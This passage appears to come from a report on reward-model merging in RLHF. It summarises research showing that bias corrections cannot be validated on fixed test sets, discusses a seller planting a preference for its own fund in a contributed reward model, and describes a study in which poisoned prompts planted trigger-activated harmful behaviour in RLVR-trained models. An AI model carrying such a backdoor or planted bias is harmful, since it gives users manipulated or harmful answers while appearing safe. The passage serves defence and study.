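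Lamparth and colleagues also prove that tests on a fixed set of answers can't rule this out. They construct four cases that differ only in the starting policy. The reward model, the correction and the test scores are the same in all four, even for a tester who knows the true quality of every answer. After training, the correction works cleanly in the first case, works but introduces another bias in the second, replaces one bias with another in the third, and just makes the policy worse in the fourth. None of the 30 published correction methods they surveyed came with enough evidence to show which of these had happened.

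They recommend trying the corrected reward model on at least two starting policies and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in the resulting answers. They also recommend checking whether the correction changed the spread of the scores, because a different spread changes the effective strength of the drift penalty.

That experiment concerned an ordinary bias in a single reward model, but a planted preference could behave similarly. If the merger penalises the name of the seller's fund, the seller's model may still reward praise for that type of fund or criticism of its competitors. Dropping the model removes all of these preferences at once. The merger should still check the new policy for side effects, because the balance among the remaining contributors has changed.

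### Rewards that a program can check

For some tasks, the merger doesn't need contributed reward models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each answer, for instance by comparing it with the known solution to a maths problem or by running tests on code, so contributors have no reward model in which to plant a preference.

An attacker can still poison the prompts. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained five language models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on maths, science and coding tasks. They added 200 poisoned prompts, about 2% of the training data, and did not change the checking program. When the trigger was present, the trained models gave harmful answers 61% to 76% of the time, compared with 11% to 26% for models trained on clean data. Without the trigger, they were about as safe as the clean models and solved the tasks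 about as well.

A checking program tests only what it was written to test, so harmful text elsewhere in an answer doesn't lower the policy's reward. Anyone who uses RLVR should write or screen the prompts as carefully as they would screen a reward model, and probably score the whole answer for safety as well. Using checkable rewards wherever they exist would prevent the investment seller from influencing the rewards for maths and coding. It wouldn't help with questions about investments, because no program can check whether investment advice is good.
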